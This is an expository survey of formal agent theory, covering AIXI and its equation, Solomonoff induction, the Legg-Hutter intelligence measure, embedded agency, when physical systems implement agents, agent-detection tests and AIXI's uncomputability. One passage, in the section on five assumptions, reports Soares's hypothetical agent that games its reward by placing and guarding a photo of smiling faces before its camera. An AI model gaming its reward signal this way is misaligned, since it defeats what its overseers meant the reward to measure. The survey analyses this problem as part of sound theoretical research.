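# From formal agent models to machines that could be built

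## The ideal agent and what it assumes

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Formal agent models are mathematical definitions of such systems, precise enough to support proofs about how well the agent will do. The best known is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It defines an agent that learns and plans as well as possible, on average, across every environment that a computer program could produce. No computer can run AIXI, and its definition ignores the fact that any physical machine has limited computation, sits inside the world it acts on, and can break. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Hutter, still call AIXI the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence, but they also find a significant gap between the theory and practice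 of AI.

### Actions, observations and reward

In the model, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a number, the reward. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this with a game. In each round, a player guesses how many heads two tossed 50-cent coins will show, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The action is the guess (0, 1 or 2), the observation is the number of heads, and the reward is $1 or nothing.

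A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each action, for every possible history. "Always guess one head" is a policy. So is "keep a tally, and switch to guessing two if heads come up too often". With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so always guessing one earns an expected 50 cents a round, while always guessing zero or always guessing two earns 25 cents. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, always guessing two wins 81% of rounds and always guessing one wins 18%. The player does not know at the start which coins are on the table, so a good policy has to learn from earlier rounds.

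Expected reward also needs a time span. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round with one that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round after that. After 100 rounds the totals are about 90 and 36. The explorer catches up only around round 640. Hutter's basic definition of AIXI fixes a lifetime of *m* rounds and adds up the rewards. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, which keeps the sum finite without a fixed lifetime.

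### Simplicity and the Solomonoff prior

An agent in an unknown environment needs a list of candidate environments and starting odds for each. It cannot get those odds from data alone. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the rule "count in twos", which gives 10 next. It also fits the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, which gives 58. Most people say 10, on the principle of Occam's razor, which is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits.

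Kolmogorov complexity measures how simple a string is. The complexity K of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it on some fixed universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a trillion, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Swapping one universal computer for another changes K by at most the length of a translation program, whatever the string. However, K is not computable, so no program can find the shortest program for every string.

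The Solomonoff prior, named after Ray Solomonoff, is a probability distribution over data that gives more weight to data produced by shorter programs. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, describes it as a universal computer fed with coin tosses. The tosses spell out a particular *n*-bit program with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the weight.

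Learning then works by elimination. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes eliminating every program whose output contradicts the latest observation, then predicting the next observation by the weight of the programs that remain. After 2, 4, 6, 8, the counting program and the polynomial both remain, with more weight on the counting program. If the next number is 58, the counting program is eliminated. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that such predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever the data come from a computable distribution.

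### The AIXI equation, term by term

AIXI joins this way of predicting to a way of planning. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the definition as follows, for the action at step *k* of a lifetime of *m* steps:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

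- *q* is a program, a candidate for the environment, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. Its weight is 2 to the power −ℓ(*q*), as in the Solomonoff prior.
- The last sum adds up the weights of all programs which, when the universal computer *U* runs them on the actions *a*₁ to *aₘ*, output exactly the observations and rewards *o*₁*r*₁ to *oₘrₘ*. Steps 1 to *k*−1 have already happened, so a program that gets the past wrong drops out. All of AIXI's learning happens here.
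- The square bracket is the total reward from now to the end of the agent's life.
- The alternating "max" and "sum" signs are the planning. Each sum runs over what the environment might send back, and each "max" picks the best action once the agent has seen what came before it.
- "arg max" at the far left returns the action, among those available now, from which this tree of choices and responses yields the most.

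The weights do not add up to 1, as probabilities should. Dividing them by the total weight of the surviving programs would fix that, but it would scale the value of every action by the same factor, so the agent's choice would stay the same.

A toy example shows how the parts work together. Suppose only two programs still fit the agent's observations, one of 3 bits and one of 4 bits, so the shorter is twice as likely. Under both, pressing a left button gives a reward of 0.5. Pressing a right button always gives 0 under the shorter program and 1 under the longer one. With one step left, the expected reward is 0.5 for left and 1/3 for right, so AIXI presses left. With three steps left, pressing left every time yields 1.5. Pressing right first yields 1/3 on average and also reveals which program is true, after which the agent can expect 2/3 per step, for a total of 5/3. AIXI therefore presses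 right. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because it explores when doing so raises the total reward it expects, and it stops once learning more would add little to that total.

The lifetime *m* can cause odd behaviour. Soares describes a version of the agent that always looks *h* steps ahead and can press a button that gives a reward of −1 immediately, 10 after *h* steps and −100 one step later. The agent presses the button again and again because, at each press, the −100 is one step beyond its horizon.

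### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula gives each policy π a score:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

Here μ is an environment in *E*, the set of computable environments with capped reward, *V* is the policy's expected total reward in μ, and the weight halves for each extra bit in the environment's shortest description. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does well in one fairly complex environment and badly in nearly all others. A crude learner that tallies which actions led to reward after which observations scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in many environments.

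AIXI maximises this score almost by construction. Υ is, up to a constant factor, the expected reward of an agent placed in an environment drawn at random with probability proportional to 2 to the power −K(μ). To maximise it, a policy must choose, after every history, the action with the highest expected future reward, given what the history reveals about which environment was drawn. The AIXI equation computes that action. The match is exact once both formulas use the same weights and the same rule for adding up reward. Legg and Hutter say that their measure descends from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to mirror AIXI.

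The theorem that AIXI is the most intelligent agent is not evidence that Υ measures intelligence. The case for Υ rests on the informal definition of intelligence and on Occam's razor, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter concede that choosing a different universal computer can change which of two agents scores higher, and that they know of no elegant fix.

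The ideal agent is also optimal only on average, as Genewein and colleagues stress, and another agent may do better in a particular environment. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, notes that agents with built-in knowledge of the Earth would outperform AIXI there, and that nobody should want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Legg and Hutter describe a questioner who points to ten-dollar notes one by one and hands over each note when the player says yes. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, but this time the questioner shoots the player. A player not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might have said no and lived.

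### Five assumptions

The definition depends on five assumptions, and all of them fail, or at least come under strain, when the agent is a physical machine.

- Computation is free. AIXI weighs infinitely many programs at every step, and some of them never finish. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, point out that an agent built to this specification would compute forever and never act. Even AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable variant with a cap *l* on program length and *t* on running time, needs computation of the order of *t*·2ˡ.
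- There is a Cartesian boundary, a fixed line between agent and environment that only observations and actions cross. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, draws the two as a pair of Turing machines (idealised computers that read and write on tapes). They share one tape for actions and one for observations and rewards. Each also has a work tape that the other cannot reach. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to someone playing a video game, who sees the game only through the screen and touches it only through the controller.
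- The world cannot alter the agent's program. This follows from the private work tape: the environment can send bad news, but it cannot erase the agent's memory, rewrite its code or cut its power. Orseau and Ring warn that an agent which does not recognise that outside forces could alter its memory or its computer may take large risks.
- The true environment is among the hypotheses, an assumption called realizability. Hutter asks only that the environment be computable, which sounds mild. But AIXI is not computable, so no program on its list describes a world with AIXI in it, and the agent can count neither itself nor another AIXI as part of its surroundings. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, widen the list to admit such agents. Some guarantees outlive the assumption: as MIRI explains, AIXI's predictions can never lose more than a fixed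 amount against any program on the list, about 100 bits in the case of a 100-bit program. The existing proofs that its actions are good do need realizability.
- The goal arrives as a reward signal. Hutter's reason is practical: humans will one day be part of the agent's environment and will want to dictate what counts as good. But the agent then maximises the number it receives, whatever the number was supposed to stand for. Soares imagines a camera-equipped agent that earns reward when smiling faces appear in its video feed. A very capable one would put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the lens and guard it.

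### Approximation and formulation

Two gaps separate AIXI from a machine that could be built. One is a gap of approximation, where the ideal solves the right problem but takes too much computation to run. Chess is the standard example. Searching every line of play to the end would give perfect moves, but no computer can do it. Programs instead search part of the way, and they play better the more they search. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) recommends this approach for intelligence in general, starting with the exact principle and deriving workable approximations from it.

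The other is a gap of formulation, in which the ideal solves a different problem from the one the machine faces. More computing power then only solves the wrong problem better. Hutter observed in 2003 that unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because nobody had yet defined the driving problem well enough. He offered AIXI as the missing definition. Soares agrees that if AIXI were that definition, all that would remain of the problem of general intelligence would be to approximate it. He argues that it is not, and his best evidence is a small game.

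In the Heating Up game, an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take a single prize, or it can crack the box open and take all ten, but working out how to open the box requires a very heavy calculation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The reward therefore depends on how the agent computes as well as on what it does. If two programs sent the same action but one ran hot and the other cool, only the cool one would get the prizes. An environment in Hutter's sense responds only to actions, so it cannot represent the game, and the Legg-Hutter score leaves the game out. A faster computer would let AIXI's sum include more programs, but none of them would respond to the heat.

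This division, which treats free computation as a matter of approximation and the other four assumptions as matters of formulation, is not exact. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a machine smaller than its world cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about that world, so limited computation changes the kind of reasoning the machine needs as well as how much it can do. How much the formulation gap matters depends on the machine. A chess program on a guarded server comes close to having a Cartesian boundary, and its designers can usually ignore the heat. A system that can reach its own code, its power supply or the people who reward it has no such boundary.

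Genewein and colleagues report that algorithms that both follow from AIXI theory and scale up remain elusive, and that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. They compare it to thermodynamics, which does not provide the plans for an engine. This record does not settle which gap is responsible, because either the amount of computation required or a wrongly stated problem would explain it.

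People who want a better ideal also disagree about its purpose. Orseau and Ring seek an equation of practical intelligence whose solution could run on a computer, even if finding that solution is uncomputable. They propose the space-time embedded agent, whose program is stored and executed by the environment. Demski and Garrabrant do not require a program that runs. In the MIRI text, they imagine a programmer who complains that a theorist's model is intractable. The theorist replies that the model is meant to explain something that also holds for programs one would run, and Demski and Garrabrant agree. They object that AIXI defines rationality through an agent far bigger than its world, which leaves out problems any smaller agent has to solve. They would count a proof about what a smaller agent can and cannot know of itself as progress, even if it brought Orseau and Ring no nearer to a program.

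## When a physical system counts as running an agent

A physical machine goes through only one history, but a policy is a mathematical rule that covers every possible history. To claim that the machine runs the policy, we have to match its physical states with the states of a program. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that such matches are far too easy to find, because every ordinary object open to its surroundings implements every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a finite list of states and a table that gives the next state for each one, such as any computer with a fixed memory. If Putnam is right, we learn nothing about an object from being told that it runs a particular program, because nearly every object does.

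### A rock and a two-state machine

*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument with a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. Between 12:00 and 12:07, a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it slightly. We can divide the seven minutes into seven stretches and call the rock's conditions during them s₁ to s₇. We can then define a physical state *a* as "in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and a physical state *b* as "in s₂, s₄ or s₆", so that the rock goes through *a, b, a, b, a, b, a*. If we map *a* to A and *b* to B, the rock matches the machine step for step. The same method works for any other automaton without inputs, since we can write down its sequence of states and group the rock's conditions to match.

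Chalmers replies that implementation concerns what would happen as well as what did. A mapping counts only if it holds for every transition in the machine's table, including transitions from states that the system never entered, and only if the system would make the transition however it came to be in the starting state. The rock fails this test because a warm breeze at 12:03 might have put it in a condition for which Putnam's mapping has no label. Chalmers does not rely on the more obvious objection that *a* and *b* are gerrymandered, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would rule out such mappings.

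This reply has limited force against the alternating machine, because the run visits both A and B, leaving no unvisited states, and reliability is easy to supply. It only takes attaching a clock to the rock, meaning any part that steps through a fixed sequence regardless of its surroundings. If we label the clock's ticks A and B in turn, the rock with the clock implements the alternating machine. Chalmers accepts this, and also proves that an object with a clock and a dial (a part that stays in whichever of many positions it is set to) implements every automaton without inputs. He regards the result as harmless, since such an automaton can only follow a fixed sequence of states.

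Adding an input to the machine changes whether the rock implements it. Suppose that the machine swaps A and B when it receives a 1 and stays where it is when it receives a 0. Given six 1s, it goes through ABABABA, just as the rock did. If the third input had been 0, the machine would have stayed in A, but the rock with its clock would still have gone on to *b*. The rock therefore does not implement this machine, although a light switch with the right wiring does. An agent also responds to inputs, and its policy covers observations it never received, so a match on the observations it did receive cannot establish which policy it has.

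Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, retreats to the weaker claim that, over a finite period, every open system implements the *trace* of a given automaton, the sequence of states on one run. Chalmers had already granted something close to this. A trace is not enough for the theory of agents, because an expected reward is a sum over possible runs, including those that did not happen. Whether a trace is enough for a mind is a separate dispute.

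Even when inputs are taken into account, two machines with the same policy can compute differently. For example, one machine might output 0 whatever happens, while another tests whether each input number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. Chalmers shows that a system with the right outputs, a dial and a record of its past inputs implements every automaton with those outputs, because each possible record can be labelled with the state that the automaton would have reached. The first machine would therefore count as a prime-tester if it had a dial and kept a record of its inputs, which he finds quite counterintuitive.

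Chalmers's fix is to give states an internal structure. In his combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a list of components, like memory cells, and each component must occupy its own physical region. The mapping must hold for every recombination of the components. In a fake implementation, each part would need to keep a record of all the others. With three parts, the fake would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers concedes that such fakes remain logically possible. He also worries that requiring separate regions is too strict, because a computer with virtual memory moves the same component between physical locations.

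How much of this matters depends on the purpose. The Legg-Hutter score depends only on the policy, so the zero-printer and the prime-tester get the same score, and the notebook causes no problem there. In the Heating Up game, where a hot computation destroys the prizes, the two would get different results, and determining which of them the machine is running would require Chalmers's finer account.

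### An agent as a region of a world

Chalmers takes the object as given and asks what it computes. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) instead start from a whole world and mark out an agent inside it. Their example world is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of squares that are each black or white. A black square stays black if two or three of its eight neighbours are black, and a white square turns black if exactly three are.

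1. The state of the world assigns a symbol to every place, with only finitely many places not blank, and a computable rule turns each state into the next. The world also has to be a universal computer. Life qualifies because its patterns can simulate a universal Turing machine.
2. The rule has to be local and uniform. What happens at a place depends only on a finite neighbourhood, and in the same way everywhere.
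3. Pick a finite region, Θ. Its next state depends on its present state and on a boundary around it. In Life a single square has a boundary of 8 squares for one step and 24 for two. A block of ten by ten has 44 for one step and 800 for ten, because influence creeps inward by one square per step.
4. Name some places *X* as the input and some places *Y* as the output. A function *u* gives the region's next internal state from its present state and the input. Another function, π, gives the output.
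5. Require that for some number of steps *k*, the *k*-step boundary of Θ is exactly *X*. In symbols, *b*ᵏ(Θ) = *X*.

When the condition in step 5 holds, the region is equivalent to a policy with memory acting in a partially observable Markov decision process. This is the standard model of an environment that the agent sees only in part, and whose next state depends only on its present state and the agent's action. The equivalence holds because, for *k* steps, anything outside Θ can affect the inside only through *X*, so the internal state and the input determine what the region does. The state of the environment is the whole grid, the action is what appears on *Y*, and the observation is what appears on *X*.

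The theorem recovers something like a Cartesian boundary in a world that has no built-in boundary around the agent, but it does not distinguish agents from other regions. Lewandowski and colleagues note that a uniform local rule gives *every* finite region a boundary. An empty patch of Life therefore seems to meet the condition for *k* = 1, if the ring of squares around it is treated as the input and its own edge squares as the output.

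The region is also a fixed set of places, so the definition excludes agents that move. A glider, for example, is a five-square pattern that shifts one square diagonally every four steps, and it soon leaves any region drawn around it. The boundary does not protect the program inside Θ. A stream of gliders could scramble it, a danger central to Orseau and Ring's model. The theorem would still hold because *u* also covers scrambled states, so the region would still have a policy, but not the one its designer wanted.

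A finite region, however large, has finitely many states, so there are patterns of input and output that it cannot produce, a limit that AIXI does not have.

### Interactivity, and an experiment

Lewandowski and colleagues use this limit to motivate a goal for agents that need no external reward. They call it interactivity. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, along with a conditional version, *K*(*x* | *y*), in which the program that prints *x* gets *y* for free. The behaviour of an agent is its sequence of inputs and outputs. Its interactivity over the next *T* steps is

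$$\mathbb{I}_T = K(\text{next } T \text{ steps of behaviour}) - K(\text{next } T \text{ steps of behaviour}\mid\text{past behaviour})$$

An agent that always does the same thing scores near zero because the first term is small. An agent that tosses coins also scores near zero, because its past does not help to predict its future, so the two terms cancel. A high score requires behaviour that is complex without knowledge of the past but simple given it. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the best achievable score rises with the agent's capacity and exceeds that capacity by at most a constant.

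They propose, as a speculative thesis, that interactivity measures a capability for continual adaptation. But a machine that stores a million random bits and plays them in a loop would score about a million over the next pass without having adapted to anything. This machine would probably score lower on the version of the measure they use in practice, since a predictor could learn the loop and then have nothing left to learn.

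Because *K* is uncomputable, the practical version replaces program length with prediction error. A predictor forecasts the agent's future behaviour, and the score is the squared error of a frozen copy of the predictor minus that of a copy that keeps learning. The agent therefore looks for behaviour that it cannot yet predict but can learn to predict as it goes.

The experiment has no outside world. The agent's only input is its previous action, which is a list of 1,000 numbers. A policy network turns that list into the next action. At each step, the program rolls out ten future actions, measures the gap between the frozen predictor and the learning one, and adjusts the policy to widen that gap. It then takes one action and updates the learning predictor. The predictor is always linear. The policy network is deep and either nonlinear, with ReLU units that set negative numbers to zero, or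 linear, without those units.

The nonlinear network's score collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. The linear network kept its score up by producing a slowly changing wave, which a fixed linear predictor can follow only briefly. Making the linear network wider raised the score slightly, and making it deeper raised it a lot.

This is not very strong evidence about which networks keep learning under one training method. The networks had at most four layers, but the method differentiates through ten steps of learning, so the effective depth reached 40. Lewandowski and colleagues say that the resulting instability could partly explain the difference, and that standard ways of tuning such agents may not be feasible here. The experiment did not place any agent in the Game of Life or a similar world, so it adds nothing to the theorem on the question of when a region counts as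 an agent.

### Tests for finding agents

If every region has a policy, we need another criterion to distinguish a mouse from a stone. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes comparing two descriptions of the same behaviour. In the *device* description, the system maps inputs directly to outputs. In the *agent* description, it pursues a specified goal, with occasional mistakes. Each description starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule updates the probabilities as more behaviour is observed. The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that treating something as an agent is a useful strategy for predicting its behaviour.

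They tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle can be described as a device, which reacts only to the kind of square in front of it and its own last move, or as an agent, which wants to reach one of the balloons. The numbers below are the negative natural logarithm of the probability each description gives to the triangle's path, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

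| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, at 92% |

The gap of 6.85 on the straight path means odds of about 940 to 1. The roundabout path still counts as an agent's because the balloon was hard to reach and few simple reactions would have led there. The fourth path counts as an agent's only if agents can change goals. If they are restricted to a single goal, the agent figure rises to 92.14 and the method classifies the path as a device's. Another limitation is that the method has to choose between the two descriptions even when both are poor, as they are for the random path.

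Orseau and colleagues accept that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the observer's prior knowledge and resources. Their test also requires somebody to have first separated the system from its surroundings and identified its inputs and outputs, as the construction in the Game of Life does.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object, much as Chalmers did to Putnam, that a test based only on what a system did can count a lucky result as purposeful. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They add that compression cannot help when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, because the description of its behaviour is already as short as possible.

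Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, these two figures swap, and a mouse that wants cheese switches to left after learning about the change over repeated trials.

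The experimenter can also identify the mouse's goal. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, and lets the mouse learn this, the mouse stops responding to how slippery the ice is. This shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese. Its response to the cheese does not depend on any further effect of the cheese in the model, so the cheese is the goal. An algorithm can run such tests on every pair of variables and label the decisions and the goals.

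Kenton and colleagues prove that the labels are right under five assumptions. Two of them are that every agent chooses optimally in every situation and that the experimenter can set the mechanism behind each variable to any deterministic function. Both are hard to meet outside a simulation. Under weaker conditions, the algorithm still finds the decisions but may also label other things as decisions.

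Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for such a heater. Likewise, a process that trains a policy by reward is an agent, but the policy it produces generally is not once it is frozen. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight about where simple agents get their goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the method because adding or removing the variables that represent mechanisms can change the verdict on essentially the same causal model. It also objects that the method assumes some variables represent utilities and gives only a yes or a no, and it proposes a continuous measure instead.

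Neither test draws the line around the system in the first place. Markov blankets are the best-known attempt to do that. A blanket is a set of states *b* that screens off the inside of a system, μ, from the outside, η. In the formula that *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* gives,

$$p(\eta,\mu\mid b)=p(\eta\mid b)\,p(\mu\mid b)$$

Supporters of the free-energy principle, a theory of self-organising systems that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, use Markov blankets to define where an agent ends and its environment begins. A Markov blanket is a set of states that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Once you know those states, you can't learn anything more about the outside by studying the inside. For a bacillus, the blanket includes the cell membrane, and for a brain, it consists of sensory receptors and muscles.

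Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object that this mixes up two uses of the same mathematics. A "Pearl blanket" is a tool for inference in a statistical model that somebody has chosen, whereas a "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary in the world. They argue that the success of the mathematics does not justify moving from the first to the second without additional philosophical premises. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree about the danger but see a continuum of interpretations between the two. Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, disputes the distinction itself.

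The supporters' own results may be a bigger problem than the objection for using Markov blankets to find agents. *On Bayesian mechanics* argues that essentially all physical systems have Markov blankets. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) reports that the probability of finding one approaches 1 as systems grow more complex, although these are "soft" blankets that do not seal the inside off completely. If so, a blanket separates an inside from an outside, but having one does not distinguish a mouse from a stone. The ring around a patch of Life has the same limitation.

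Many systems also appear to have several blankets at once, and a candle flame keeps exchanging matter with the air around it. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) attributes much of this trouble to the assumption that blankets don't move, and offers a method for finding boundaries that do. The method would help with gliders and flames, but we would still need a test such as the causal one to tell which of the objects it finds pursue goals.

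### The interpreter and the reference machine

Identifying a machine and its boundary does not settle what accounts for its performance. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that the idea of intelligent software is flawed, because what a program does depends on the hardware that interprets it. He calls this mistake "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind and body. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) writes the argument as *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)), where *f*₁ is the software, *f*₂ is the hardware that turns it into behaviour, and *f*₃ is the environment that determines whether the behaviour succeeds. Because success depends on all three, a claim about it cannot rest on the software alone.

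In the coin-guessing game, for example, a program that always guesses two heads wins 81% of rounds if each of the two coins lands heads nine times in ten. The same program wins 1% of rounds on a machine whose wiring swaps the outputs for zero and two.

This is correct, but it shows less than Bennett suggests. The Legg-Hutter measure scores policies, and a policy is already the behaviour that software and hardware produce together. The argument allows that behaviour to be excellent, but it shows that we can't infer "this program is intelligent wherever it runs" from "this is the best policy". An engineer can usually solve this problem by specifying the chip, as long as the chip meets its specification. The argument matters most when the hardware can fail or the agent can change it. Bennett proposes formalising software, hardware and environment together, and concludes from this that general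 AI will be safer but more limited than theorists have supposed.

However, the Legg-Hutter measure has its own interpreter, which is harder to settle on. This is the universal computer that fixes how simple each environment is. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* summarises a related result by Jan Leike and Hutter, from *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), as showing that the choice of universal machine can make any software agent optimal by this measure.

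The choice of universal computer can give any computable policy, such as "always guess one head", a near-maximal score. We can build a universal computer on which the one-bit program 0 describes an environment that gives a total reward of 1 to an agent that follows the policy forever, and no reward from the first departure onwards. Every other program has to start with a 1 and ten further bits of padding. This environment then has weight 1/2, and all the others together have at most 1/2,048. The chosen policy scores at least 1/2, and no policy can score more than 1/2 + 1/2,048, so the chosen policy gets at least 99.9% of the maximum score.

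Switching computers changes the complexity of anything by at most a constant, but that constant appears in an exponent here, so eleven bits change the result by a factor of 2,048. Nobody would choose this computer, and the construction does not make the lazy policy good at real tasks. It does mean that "optimal according to Υ" is uninformative until someone specifies the universal computer and explains why it is a reasonable choice.

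Lewandowski and colleagues avoid choosing an arbitrary reference machine by using the environment itself, which is possible because their environments are universal computers. In the Game of Life, something is then simple if a small pattern of squares can produce it. This fixes the measure of simplicity within any one world, but agents in worlds with different rules are scored with different measures.

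## Limited computation: definitions with a budget and programs that approximate AIXI

Choosing a universal computer determines which agent AIXI is, but no program can compute what that agent would do. One response is to include a limit on computation in the definition of a good agent. The other is to keep AIXI as the definition and build programs that approximate it. How closely they can do so depends on how uncomputable AIXI is, which is known fairly precisely.

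### Degrees of uncomputability

A program can approximate some quantities that it cannot compute, such as the weight the Solomonoff prior gives to a string. It runs every candidate program in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adds a candidate's weight to a running total once its output starts with the string. The total only goes up, and it approaches the right value. But nobody can tell how much is still missing, because a candidate that has printed nothing for a million steps may print the string on the next one. Such a quantity is limit-computable, meaning that a program's approximations converge to it but the program never indicates when they have reached the right answer. For harder quantities, even this is impossible without a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program will ever stop.

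Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, worked out where AIXI falls on this scale. They hold that an ideal for a perfect agent must be limit-computable to be of any use in guiding practical research.

Their proof that no version of AIXI is computable works by contradiction. Suppose a program computes AIXI's policy. Then one could write an environment that runs this program alongside the agent, gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the program does, and gives a reward of 1 in every round after the agent first departs from it. This environment is computable, so it is on AIXI's list with some weight *w*. AIXI follows its own policy there, so it gets no reward, and its expected reward falls toward 0. But departing once would give an expected reward of at least *w*. Once AIXI's expected reward falls below *w*, departing is the better action, which contradicts the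 assumption that the program computes AIXI's policy.

Ties make exact AIXI even harder to compute. If one action is worth more than another, good enough estimates of the two values will eventually show it. If the values are exactly equal, the estimates keep getting closer, but a program can't distinguish a tie from a tiny difference at any finite stage. An agent that only has to come within some margin ε of the best value can ignore the problem. The margin can also shrink towards zero over the agent's life, at any computable rate, so the agent loses little by accepting it.

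Endless lifetimes cause a different difficulty. Hutter's original definition for that case counts only the rewards in histories that never end, although some programs on AIXI's list eventually stop responding. In an example like one Leike and Hutter give, pressing a left button gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while pressing a right button gives a reward of 0.01, after which the environment continues forever without further reward. Under the original definition, AIXI presses the right button. Leike and Hutter propose adding up every reward received, which favours the left button. This also makes the agent easier to approximate, because rewards are never negative and so the total can only rise as the calculation extends further ahead.

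| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | limit-computable | computable |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | at most one level above limit-computable | limit-computable |
| AIXI with an endless lifetime, counting only histories that never end | at most two levels above | at most one level above |
| AIXI with an endless lifetime, counting all rewards | at most one level above | limit-computable |

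The entries are upper limits. The proofs do not establish whether exact AIXI with a fixed lifetime is limit-computable. They do show that, with some universal computers, even a nearly optimal agent is not limit-computable in Hutter's original endless version. Comparing the top row with the others shows that much of the difficulty comes from learning, because near-optimal planning is computable in a known environment but not when the agent has to consider every program.

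A nearly optimal AIXI keeps the ideal's guarantee, but only in the limit of an infinite computation. A machine with a deadline can stop the approximation early and use the current result, but there is no bound on how wrong that result is. Hutter calls the convergence extremely slow and of no direct practical use. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains another limit-computable agent with the same limitation. This agent is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that its shortfall from the best possible value, averaged over time, goes to zero.

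### AIXI*tl*

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter's 2000 paper, already included a computable variant of AIXI. The variant runs every program of at most *l* bits for at most *t* steps per round and uses the best output, but it is difficult to tell which output is best.

One option was to keep AIXI's sum over environments but leave out those that are too long or too slow. Hutter dropped this because it would achieve too little in chess. The resulting agent would outplay anyone who searches by brute force in a reasonable time, but such players are very poor. AIXI*tl* therefore runs programs that represent candidate policies instead of candidate environments. In every round, each program outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward. A bad program could output an enormous estimate, so Hutter admits only programs with a proof that they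 never overestimate this reward.

1. Write out every string of *l_P* bits. Keep those that are valid proofs, in some chosen formal system, that a particular program's estimate never exceeds the expected reward that AIXI's prior gives it.
2. Discard any of these programs that is longer than *l* bits.
3. In each round, run all the remaining programs on the history so far. If one has not finished after *t* steps, stop it and set its estimate to 0.
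4. Carry out the action that comes with the highest estimate, receive the next observation and reward, and return to step 3.

Suppose three programs pass the check. One estimates 5 and would earn 6. Another estimates 7 and would earn 7. The third would earn 9, but it cannot justify an estimate above 0. AIXI*tl* follows the program that estimates 7.

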